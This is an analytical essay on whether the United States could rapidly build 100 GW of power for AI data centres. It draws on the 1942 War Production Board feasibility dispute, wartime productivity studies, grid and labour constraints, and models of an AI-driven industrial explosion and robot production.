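Engineers have begun to treat bridge power as a standard way to build. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) sets out a schedule in which gas generators and batteries start a site after about 24 months, the main transformer follows at 36 months and the grid connection at 48 to 60. Its simulations suggest that gas and batteries can keep the supply stable in the meantime. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will have on-site gas plants. But an air permit for such a plant can take a year or more even in Texas, and Pandey and colleagues report that on-site generation has already delayed one of the other large Stargate sites.

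### Using less at peak hours

Flexible demand needs the least new equipment because it draws on plants that are often partly idle. Coal and combined-cycle gas plants have run at 50–55% of capacity on average over the past decade, according to S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand*.

Epoch AI explains that data centres would spread the 0.25% cut behind the 76 GW estimate over about 85 hours a year, usually by slowing down instead of stopping. A 1% cut would free 126 GW, more than the 100 GW test case. The 0.25% cut would cost the 100,000-chip site about $5 million a year in lost rent, which it earns in less than a day. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* adds that AI users might notice slower and less reliable service on very hot days.

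A company could avoid even that by running its own generators or batteries during those hours. Bridge power therefore makes flexible demand easier, because a site with enough turbines for an emergency can accept a grid connection that the utility may interrupt.

There is some evidence that this works. Ghosh and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a large cloud data centre cut its power use by 25% for three hours without breaking its service guarantees. Google has agreed to flexible arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee. But nobody has tried anything close to 76 GW, and researchers at Epoch AI warn that that figure may be too optimistic. When PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed a scheme that could become mandatory, data-centre companies objected that it singled them out for worse service than existing customers. Spare capacity at a power plant also doesn't help a data centre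 whose local lines and substation are full.

### From 1 GW to 100

Private builders can power a gigawatt quickly. Whether they can do it a hundred times over in five years is much less certain, because the fast projects relied on things that are in short supply. xAI found a disused power plant and a regulator willing to let it start without a permit. Solaris owned only about 600 MW of turbines in September 2025, and about 400 MW of that was already serving xAI. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued building to eventually exhaust the supply of rental turbines and spare grid capacity.

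Small generators also become a burden in large numbers. At the average size of the machines in Southaven, 100 GW would take about 4,500 turbines, not counting spares. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2 GW plant of 5 MW engines would need 500 of them and almost 40 services a week. At 100 GW, that becomes 25,000 engines and about 2,000 services a week. Small turbines also waste fuel. A combined-cycle plant is 50–80% more efficient than a simple turbine, so running the test case on simple turbines would burn at least 50% more gas. This is acceptable for a single site that needs power quickly, but 100 GW would require many more wells and pipelines and cause far more pollution.

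Solar avoids the fuel problem, but the test case would need more than 300 GW of panels, because it uses 80 GW on average and panels produce about a quarter of their rated output over a year. That doesn't allow for cloudy weeks. At the 2024 rate, the whole country would install only 200 GW in five years. There is enough land nationally. By Epoch AI's figures, 300 GW of panels would cover about 9,000 square kilometres, less than 1% of the country's sunniest land.

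Private building is also well short of the pace the test case requires. In March 2024, SemiAnalysis forecast that American AI power demand would rise from about 3 GW in 2023 to more than 28 GW by 2026, and Pandey and colleagues later judged the forecast very accurate. That is an increase of a little over 8 GW a year, while the test case requires 20 GW a year. The pace is rising unevenly. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data-centre capacity planned for 2026 was facing delays or cancellation, which it attributes to shortages of power equipment. The delays could still last only months, as Epoch AI predicted, but cancellations are harder to reconcile with that view unless the companies build elsewhere.

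Many people in the industry think the problem is worse than Epoch AI does. McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, started from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing. Asked what would do most to speed up access to computing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered "Electrons", according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. Epoch AI replies that companies have an incentive to complain, since complaints may bring them cheaper power. This is a fair point about Altman, but it doesn't explain the cancelled projects.

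Private companies may be able to pay for everything they need, but they can't approve their own grid connections or rewrite the rules for flexible customers. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* estimates that reforms to permitting, interconnection and the use of existing lines could add substantially to the power available by 2030 if the government acts quickly. Those reforms would make the private route faster without putting factories under state direction, but they wouldn't produce more turbines. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* considers the gas build-out technically feasible but warns that its pace will strain supply chains and the workforce.

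## The case that the economy could not supply a crash programme

Sceptics accept that a government or a group of AI companies could pay for 100 GW of power, but doubt that suppliers could deliver it. The supply of turbines, transformers and trained electricians can grow only so much in a few years, and further orders raise prices instead of output. Something like this may already be happening with gas plants. Berg and Ho priced them at about $1,000 per kilowatt, but those at Portsmouth are expected to cost $3,600. The Manhattan Project's peak annual budget, in today's terms, would buy about 120 GW at the first price and 34 GW at the second.

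Ordering too many plants at once can also reduce the number that get finished. Suppose a programme starts ten power plants, each needing several large transformers, but manufacturers can make only enough for six plants. A planner who knew this would start six and finish six. If all ten start and the manufacturers divide the transformers evenly, every plant gets 60% of what it needs and none opens. Meanwhile, nobody else can use the steel, copper and labour that went into them.

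### The feasibility dispute of 1942

American officials argued over whether the economy could supply a crash programme during the first year after Pearl Harbor. The War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of war industry, set up a Planning Committee in February 1942 under the economist Robert Nathan. Simon Kuznets, who later won a Nobel prize, led its research, and Stacy May was the board's director of statistics. All three wanted to know whether the country could make everything the armed forces were ordering.

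They used the national accounts to forecast national income, subtracted what civilians and industry needed, and treated the rest as the limit for weapons and war construction. Kuznets then checked this limit against supplies of raw materials, machine tools and labour, according to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Lacey's history of the dispute.

The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record that at the first meeting Nathan put the limits at $40 billion for 1942 and $60 billion for 1943, when he expected national income to be about $125 billion. The minutes also show that military plans for 1942 were already above his limit. They had risen from $35 billion in December 1941 to $47 billion by February, and they reached $62.6 billion by mid-March. For 1943 the armed forces and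 other agencies wanted $110 billion. Soldiers' pay and food would have taken about another $10 billion, leaving almost nothing for civilians.

Nathan and May wrote to the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, on 17 March to warn that pursuing these goals would produce new factories without materials and "vast quantities of semi-fabricated items which cannot be completed". They suggested cutting the 1942 goals by about a third. Construction would be cut more than most programmes, since a new factory uses steel and workers long before it makes anything.

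The goals came down over the summer, but Kuznets still found them too high when he repeated the exercise:

| When estimated | Production year | Goal | Feasible | Goal above feasible by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 1942 | $62.6 billion | $40 billion | 56% |
| March 1942 | 1943 | $110 billion | $60 billion | 84% |
| September 1942 | 1942 | $55 billion | $45–47 billion | 17–22% |
| October 1942 | 1943 | $97 billion | $75 billion | 29% |

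The 1943 goal in the last row includes work left over from 1942. By this time Kuznets could also point to damage in the factories. They were well ahead of schedule on easy items and well behind on many of the hard ones, so finished parts sat waiting for missing ones. Planned copper use over the following eighteen months exceeded supply by about 20%. Kuznets complained that each military agency set its own goals and that no single organisation was responsible for the total.

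Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supplies, objected to almost all of this. He called the data unreliable and thought the gaps between Kuznets's estimates too small to justify changing the goals. He recommended that the report "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". Nathan's committee conceded that high targets push everyone to work harder and to cut civilian production. But it thought the Army could safely have that benefit only if somebody controlled which parts factories made and when, and nobody did.

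The Army was also fighting over who would run the economy. HistoryNet reports that Somervell regarded civilian control of war industry as a plot by "leftists to take over the country". Thomas Blaisdell, a member of Nathan's committee, blamed his own side as well. He wrote that neither the board nor the Army had really wanted to control production, but that they had "wanted to prevent someone else from controlling."

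The board discussed the matter on 6 October and resolved a week later that the military programme "cannot be achieved". Its reasons included shortages of copper, alloy steel and aluminium. It also found that industry could not build enough capacity in time to make the power-plant equipment such a large programme would need. On 19 October Nelson told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, that the limit for 1943 was about $75 billion, $22 billion below the goal.

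President Roosevelt had ruled some programmes untouchable, which prevented a simpler, equal cut to all of them. Kuznets calculated that aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take $49 billion of the $75 billion, so everything else had to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion. Nelson let the Joint Chiefs choose what to postpone into 1944, which was easier for them to accept than cancellation. The Hoover Institution review credits the economists with winning the argument and with moving the invasion of Europe from 1943 to 1944.

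The economists were right that the goals were too high, but their estimate of what was feasible in 1943 rose from $60 billion to at least $75 billion in six months. Inflation may explain some of the increase, since the earlier figure, from March, was in 1941 prices. The increase is still a reason not to treat today's output of electrical transformers as a ceiling.

Even with a lower total, the board still had to decide which factories should get the copper. It had been giving orders priority ratings without checking that there was enough metal for all the orders with the same rating. One of the committee's staff partly blamed this system for companies hoarding materials. In November 1942 the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, under which it allocated steel, copper and aluminium every three months and manufacturers had to list exactly what they needed. The plan worked better than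 the ratings, according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*, but it took thousands of people to run and began only in the second quarter of 1943. The DX rating that the U.S.-China commission wants for AI is also a priority rating, so it could have the same problem if too many orders carried it.

### Two studies of wartime productivity

Factories short of workers and machines can still increase output if they learn to produce more with what they have. Advocates of mobilisation often assume that this happened in the Second World War. Two economists have tested this assumption and seem to disagree.

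Alexander Field, in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), argues that manufacturing became less productive. He measures total factor productivity, which is the output that an industry gets from its labour and capital combined:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) mainly compares 1941 with 1948. He treats both as peacetime years, because only about a twentieth of US defence spending for the war came before Pearl Harbor. He measures output as manufacturers' value added, adjusted for inflation using consumer prices, and labour in hours. His measure of capital includes factories and machines paid for by the government as well as private ones, which increases the total by half in 1944. Capital grew by 6.75% a year,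 but output didn't keep up. Productivity fell by 1.4% a year, after rising by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941.

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that productivity fell faster during the war itself, by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, or about 18% in total. This figure is less certain, because bombers had no open-market price and it is hard to measure how much better a new model was than the old one. Field attributes the fall to sudden changes in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and stoppages. He notes that labour productivity in manufacturing was also lower in 1919 than in 1914. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, calls Field's book persuasively argued, but the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

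*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) uses monthly reports that manufacturers sent to the Army Air Force, covering 61 aircraft plants and 83 models. Ilzetzki digitised the reports, which record how many hours of work went into the last plane of each month, how much floor space the plant was using and how many shifts it ran.

The government presumably sent more orders to plants that were already good at making planes, so a simple comparison of output and productivity would be misleading. Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using changes in demand that came from military strategy. When the Army wanted more bombers, for instance, orders rose at every bomber plant, efficient or not. He therefore predicted each production line's orders from the number of similar aircraft that all other plants made in the same month.

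A 1% increase in orders raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was 60–100% larger in plants that had been working closest to full capacity when the war began. These plants switched from building planes almost by hand to using production lines, sent more work to outside suppliers and limited absenteeism better than other plants did.

Both findings can be true, because Ilzetzki follows one model on one production line, while Field also counts the changeover from one product to another. Field gives the example of a factory that switches from B-24 bombers to the larger B-29. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a B-24 takes 100 units of labour at first and 60 by the end, and a B-29 then takes 300 at first and 200 by the end. Workers get faster except during the changeover. But if a B-29 is worth two B-24s, the factory ends up using 100 units of labour for the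 equivalent of one B-24, the same as at the start. If a B-29 is worth three, it uses about 67, which is a real gain.

Ilzetzki compares aircraft plants with each other in the same month, so his method also leaves out anything that affects all of them at once, such as a general shortage of aluminium. It would miss losses in other industries too, such as those of a truck factory whose steel was used for bombers.

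A mobilisation for AI would probably look more like Ilzetzki's case than the war did as a whole. Makers of turbines and transformers would mostly be producing more of what they already make, and would still have customers for it afterwards. The more the government relied on converting other factories, such as car plants, the more it would run into Field's problem. Learning also has limits. If Ilzetzki's estimate applied to a turbine factory, which is a stretch, 50% more orders would raise its productivity by about 14%, so it would still need about 30% more labour and machinery to fill them.

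### Electricians and line workers

Construction crews have fewer chances to learn in this way, because every site is different and most of the work needs qualified people. Electricians and power-line workers typically train for three to five years. An apprentice who started on the first day of the test case might qualify just as it ended. Apprentices do useful work while they train, but experienced workers have to supervise them.

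The best available estimate comes from an analysis commissioned by OpenAI, which found that the company's sites would need 20% of the skilled-trades workforce. OpenAI had announced about 7 GW of sites at the time. At that ratio, 100 GW of data centres and their power supply would need nearly three times as many people as now work in these trades. That must be too high, since the analysis may have included sites that OpenAI had not yet announced, and a crew that finishes one site can move to the next. But even if the estimate is five times too high, the programme would need more than half of the country's skilled tradespeople.

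AI companies could get many of the workers they need by paying more, as they do with turbines. Higher pay would bring some people back from retirement and persuade others to work longer hours. Most of the rest would come from other jobs, and line workers connecting data centres wouldn't be available to repair storm damage.

The war economy was also short of workers, even though the government had much greater powers over people's lives. Nathan estimated in November 1942 that industry would need 4 million workers beyond the normal labour force by the end of 1943, and Gropman describes manpower as a constant bottleneck. But the country could draw on about 5 million unemployed people at the end of 1941. Factories could also divide the work of building a bomber into thousands of small jobs and teach a newcomer one of them, which is much harder to do with a substation.

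### Households and exports

Households are already paying for data centres that don't exist yet. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to secure generating capacity up to three years in advance. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that the auction for 2027–28 cost about $16.4 billion. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that it would have cost $6.5 billion less without data centres. Almost all of the difference, $6.2 billion, came from forecasts of new ones.

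The $6.5 billion comes to just under $100 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses will pay part of it. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the supply of power would have been the same either way, and because the auction's maximum and minimum prices affected the result. Still, it fits the sceptics' account well. Expected demand has risen faster than supply, so everybody pays more for existing plants.

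Voters have noticed the cost to households, and two governors have made data centres harder to build. New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres this summer, saying that residents should not have to pay for lines built for customers who might never arrive. In August, Pennsylvania's governor removed data centres from the state's fast-track permitting programme. Sofi concludes that disputes over who pays can delay construction even where the equipment is available. A federal programme that raised household bills would probably provoke more such disputes.

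Some of the demand for power isn't real. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same data centre and then build it wherever they get power first. In Ohio, they asked the utility AEP for more than 30,000 MW. When AEP made them pay for studies, about 13,000 MW remained, and when it demanded collateral and binding contracts, they signed for only 5,642 MW. Nathan described a similar problem in 1942, when difficulty getting materials led to behaviour that exaggerated the shortages. Sceptics who add up every planned data centre will therefore overstate how far demand exceeds supply.

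Foreign buyers compete for the gas and turbines that a crash programme would need. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 100 GW of efficient gas plants running at full power would burn about 14 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and exporters of liquefied natural gas draw on the same fields and pipelines. A government could keep more gas and turbines at home, but other countries, including allies, would go without. In 1942, Nathan and May likewise listed miscellaneous foreign orders among the most promising places to cut.

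### Weapons production in a major war

If a war over Taiwan prompted the crash programme, weapons factories would have to expand at the same time. CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*, published in March 2026, estimates how much energy the factories would need in three scenarios: slightly more production than now, a peacetime build-up, and total mobilisation for a war in the Indo-Pacific lasting about five years.

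For each weapon, the estimated weight of each main material was multiplied by the energy it takes to produce a kilogram of it, from mining to finished material. The result was then multiplied by the number of weapons in each scenario. Steel takes about 25 megajoules per kilogram, aluminium 155, titanium 361 and electronics about 750. An F-35 fighter needs a lot of titanium, while missiles and drones contain a lot of electronics.

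In the war scenario, all this came to 17.4 petajoules a year. That is five times the baseline, but the United States uses about 5,700 times as much, or 99,000 petajoules a year. The war scenario's energy use averages about 0.55 GW, less than half the capacity of the New Carlisle data centre with its cooling. The 100 GW test case would use about 145 times as much energy as the war scenario.

The true figure would be higher, because CSIS covered only some weapons and left out the energy used to assemble them. But even ten times the CSIS figure would be less than 0.2% of national energy use. CSIS concludes that the country has plenty of energy for a war and that the difficulty is delivering it to particular places.

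The PJM region has about half of American aluminium capacity, 55% of titanium capacity and 31% of steel capacity. Developers also plan 48.5 GW of data centres there, equal to 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. They plan another 163 GW in Texas, which has nearly a third of the country's chip-making capacity. The Ohio figures suggest that much of this will never be built. Early in 2026, PJM's interim chief executive said that meaningful new generating capacity was unlikely before 2032, whereas the test case would end in 2031 if it began now.

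Factories can have to shut down when power is scarce or expensive. During a winter storm in February 2021, Samsung and two other chipmakers had to shut their Texas factories to save electricity for homes, and they lost hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of unfinished chips. In 2022, Century Aluminum stopped production at its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, after its power costs tripled. Power lines use aluminium, so a programme that raised electricity prices could make its own materials scarcer.

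The American Gas Foundation helped to pay for the CSIS study, which recommends faster permits for pipelines and power plants. The study's arithmetic on national energy use is easy to check, but its regional claims are less precise. It puts the wartime rise in energy demand for key materials at three to fourteen times in one place and two to six times in another. CSIS also assumes that data centres can do little to reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. If they can cut back as easily as Epoch AI believes, they could leave more power for the smelters in a crisis, although a government in an AI race might not want them to.

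### How AI compares with the war economy

AI takes a far smaller share of the economy than the war did. American government spending on goods, services and investment rose from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945, according to Ilzetzki. Even the limit that Nathan and Kuznets first proposed for 1943 was about half of national income. Investment in AI data centres and their hardware was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. In the test case, power plants would cost about $72 billion a year and data centres perhaps $540 billion a year, for a total of 2% of GDP.

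AI easily passes the economists' first test, which compares the whole programme with national income. The government wouldn't have to stop car production, as it did in 1942, or ration petrol. This is a strong argument against the view that 100 GW is beyond the American economy.

The second test, which compares the programme with the supply of each material, machine and trade, is harder to pass. The test case would take 2% of GDP but about a sixth of the country's electricity, and probably a much larger share of its electricians and large transformers. In 1942 the government freed supplies for weapons by shutting down civilian production that competed for them. A programme this small would leave civilian buyers bidding for the same equipment. The rest of the economy has plenty of engineers, welders and factory space that could be switched to these industries, but retraining and retooling would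 use up part of the five years.

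## The case that only automated labour would make expansion very fast

The fourth view is that a shortage of workers held back past mobilisations, because factories could make machines faster than anyone could find people to run them. A government short of electricians can raise their pay, but it can't manufacture more of them. If AI could direct workers and operate robots, industry could manufacture robots to do the work and use them to build more factories, power plants and robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls human labour "the critical brake on physical production" and estimates that an economy that didn't depend on it could double its output roughly every year.

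The Second World War only partly supports this case. Workers were scarce, but so were copper, alloy steel and aluminium. Advocates can answer that a copper shortage is largely a shortage of miners and mining machines, and that robots would relieve both.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

The term "industrial explosion" comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They expect the explosion to happen in three stages and call their estimates rough.

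In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI watches them through cameras, tells each one what to do next and reorganises the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the average worker's output, since the best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the mean. Better organisation could then triple output, and the manual workforce could double if office workers who had lost their jobs to AI joined it. Together, these gains could bring physical output to about ten times today's level. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years.

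Ten times is probably too high. The best firms presumably do well partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Making ten times as many transformers would also take about ten times as much copper and steel, however skilled the workers. But a much smaller gain would still help a mobilisation. Even on a generous reading of OpenAI's labour estimate, the 100 GW test case would need more than half of the country's skilled tradespeople. If AI doubled what each crew could finish, the test case would need a little over a quarter of them.

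Robots replace human workers in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast robots and their factories could then multiply. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.

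The other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that works three shifts, at twice the pace of a labourer on $40,000 a year, does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because new robot factories take time to build, then halve it because AI would do the design and management for almost nothing. Both methods therefore give about a year. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

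The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines might double in number in days or weeks. The evidence for that speed is how fast fruit flies and rats breed, which is not relevant to a five-year programme.

### Growth in an economy with two industries

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did a much more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of forum posts. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

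An economy with only two industries, power and machinery, shows how the calculation works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each $1 of machinery uses up 20 cents of electricity. A power company needs $5 of machines for every $1 of electricity it sells in a year, a machine maker needs $1 of machines for every $1 of yearly output, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. If the economy makes $100 of machinery a year, it needs $20 of electricity, and:

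Machines in use: (5 × $20) + (1 × $100) = $200

Machines worn out in a year: 10% × $200 = $20

Machines left for expansion: $100 − $20 = $80

Growth rate: $80 ÷ $200 = 40% a year

An economy growing continuously at that rate doubles in about 21 months. If every machine ran for twice as many hours, $100 of machines could produce the same output. Only $10 of them would wear out each year, so the growth rate would be 90% and output would double in about nine months.

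This example has no workers. In a real economy each new machine needs an operator, and expansion slows once everybody has a job. Binder removes that limit by treating robots and computer chips as two more products that industry makes for itself.

He then solves the same problem for 398 American industries, using tables from 2017. For each product:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

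The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries that can sustain the highest growth rate indefinitely. That rate is a ceiling, because reaching it requires people to reinvest everything and consume nothing.

### A doubling time of about a year

Binder's results, converted to doubling times, are as follows. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Added to the model | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time with plants running round the clock |
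|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Doubled cost of mining and fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Building and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Robots cost little in this model because a $30,000 robot working day and night replaces about four people and pays for itself in six weeks. In Binder's own series, with plants running round the clock, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. Binder writes that such an increase would make no significant difference to growth. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but the slowdown is larger than the one caused by mining costs or building delays.

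Metal depletion hardly slows growth in the model. Copper ore gets poorer as miners use up the best deposits, and a doubled economy would need about 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. But mining is a small part of the economy, so depletion of all the metals together lowers the growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02. Oil is a much bigger problem, because doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels left, and a fivefold increase would use more than remains.

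An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. With plants running round the clock, Binder finds a doubling time of about 17 months on nuclear power and 18 months on solar panels with four-hour batteries, both at the prices he expects in 2030. The solar figure is too optimistic, because four hours of storage isn't enough to make solar power reliably available at all times. Binder accepted this when a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised it.

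Delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because a half-built factory ties up machines that could have been multiplying elsewhere. In a version with one industry, the growth rate g satisfies:

g × e^(g × delay) = growth rate without delay

A six-month delay lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59 and raises the doubling time from 11 months to 14. A four-year delay lowers the growth rate to 0.27 and raises the doubling time to 31 months.

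Binder's main estimate allows six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Turbines and transformers take years to arrive, but the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves these waits out because most of the time is spent in a queue, and a factory needs only about three months to make a power transformer. In his fastest case, Binder also assumes that AI removes all the time regulators take. Leaving out the queue is reasonable for an economy that has been doubling its transformer factories every year, but not for a programme that starts today, which would sit behind existing orders and need the extra factories built first.

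Consumption makes the biggest difference in the table. In that row, people reinvest a little over half of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment only replaces what has worn out. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would keep reinvestment high, which is plausible in an arms race and much less certain otherwise.

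Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth. Binder repeated his calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data and got similar answers for most of them, from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, with 0.54 for the United States. He couldn't find reliable data for China but expected somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

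### Why the first doubling takes longer

The American economy's current mix of output is poorly suited to very fast growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and basic metals would have to rise from 0.6% to 6.7%. The economy has to expand these industries before it can double every year.

Binder modelled this change with the economy divided into 71 industries. He kept household consumption at its present level and let a planner invest the rest. Output of machinery and metals doubled within months. Utilities, which mainly supply electricity, were the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment for each dollar of sales. Their output took 4.3 years to double at today's working hours and 2.4 years with plants running round the clock. With building delays included, the round-the-clock time rose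 to about four years, and the next doubling took about two more years.

Part of the gain from longer hours doesn't depend on robots. Binder puts American utilities at 73% of capacity, so running them at full capacity would raise output by more than a third without any new plants. This is largely the same idle capacity that flexible data centres are meant to use, and automation wouldn't free up any more of it at peak hours.

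Even so, doubling electricity output would add more than 4,000 TWh a year, about six times what the 100 GW test case needs. If Binder's conditions held on the first day, the test case would be easy to meet. But most of the new electricity would go to factories and metal plants, since data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix. The robots would also need power. Binder allows about 1 kW each, so 100 million working continuously would use 100 GW. In his model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

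### Which assumptions matter most

Binder counts these years from the day AI and robots can do every job in the economy, which is by far his most important assumption. He wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to general intelligence and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. When Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, he commented that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood." That is fair, because they show how fast the economy could grow if the technology existed, and Binder accepts that it might arrive in 2030 or in 2050.

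He also argues that automation needn't be complete. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short again. If people still have to do half of the tasks, production can only double before that happens.

A doubling would be plenty for the test case, though, because the country needs only about a sixth more electricity. But the tasks left to people may be the ones that were already short of workers. A former accountant can't immediately join high-voltage cables, and AI that designs substations perfectly doesn't help if the crew to build them is busy elsewhere. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even if machines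 had improved as fast as they did.

Binder's planner matters less than one might expect. Real governments and companies often start more plants than the country can finish, which a planner who knows every industry's needs would never do. But the model isn't very sensitive to how much the planner invests. With half-year building delays and round-the-clock work, utilities take 4.3 years to double if the country invests half of its GDP and 5.3 years if it invests 30%.

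A more serious weakness is that the long-run model has no trade, and in the transition all the growth comes from American factories using American methods. A real programme would need Chinese gallium and Taiwanese chips long before the United States could make its own. Even 398 industries are too few to show every shortage, because a single scarce part is grouped with many plentiful ones. When a reader suggested that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, Binder doubted it but acknowledged that a larger sector could hide a problem.

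The estimate understates how fast growth could be because it assumes that production techniques stay fixed. American factories use methods that suit expensive human workers, with offices, driver's cabs and long-lasting machines that save labour. In the third part of the series, Binder removes the offices and cabs, brings average plants closer to the best ones, and lets factories use flimsier equipment or older methods. A steel mill of the 1940s, for example, employed more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. Together these changes cut the estimated doubling time to between four and eight months. Some of the inputs are weak. For instance, the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built are estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude, not measurements. A programme that struggles to complete its first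 doubling would also gain little from faster doublings much later.

### When robots could do the work

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could keep its chips, power plants and mines running and growing without any people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. This is harder than building power plants with some human help, but their reasons apply to both.

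Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by their brains, which are improving quickly, but Lee is more worried about their bodies. Human hands can feel how hard they are gripping, and human bodies last for decades and heal, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying. His example is Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that worked well when he saw them on a university campus. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot that can do what a person does to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

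Lee and Cotra agree that AI could direct human workers, which matters for a mobilisation. Lee thinks AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes people would refuse. Cotra imagines AI using unskilled workers in place of specialists. Substation work is harder to split into simple jobs than bomber production was, but an AI coach might let an apprentice do more of it safely. Somebody qualified would still have to be there. Lee points out that many jobs need a person at a particular place, such as a mine in Chile, even if a robot does 99% of the work.

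### How fast factories could make the robots

Even if perfect robot software arrived tomorrow, there would be few humanoid robots to run it on. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 of them in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a very small base. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

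The first delay is building new factories. With unlimited money, a Chinese company could build one in six to nine months, while in most Western countries it would take two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. American companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, said he expects superintelligent AI to convert car factories to make robots, as governments converted them to make weapons in wartime, and to create a robot economy within months. Converting the first factories would take most of that time, and they would still need enough parts.

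The scarcest part is the reducer, a set of precision gears that trades a motor's speed for the force a joint needs. Denain and Rivière's basic humanoid uses six planetary reducers in joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal ones in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind a year and 2 million of the second:

3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids

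The true limit is lower, because other machines use reducers too, and robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. Reducer production is easier to expand than chip production, since it doesn't need clean rooms and Chinese firms are already investing heavily in it.

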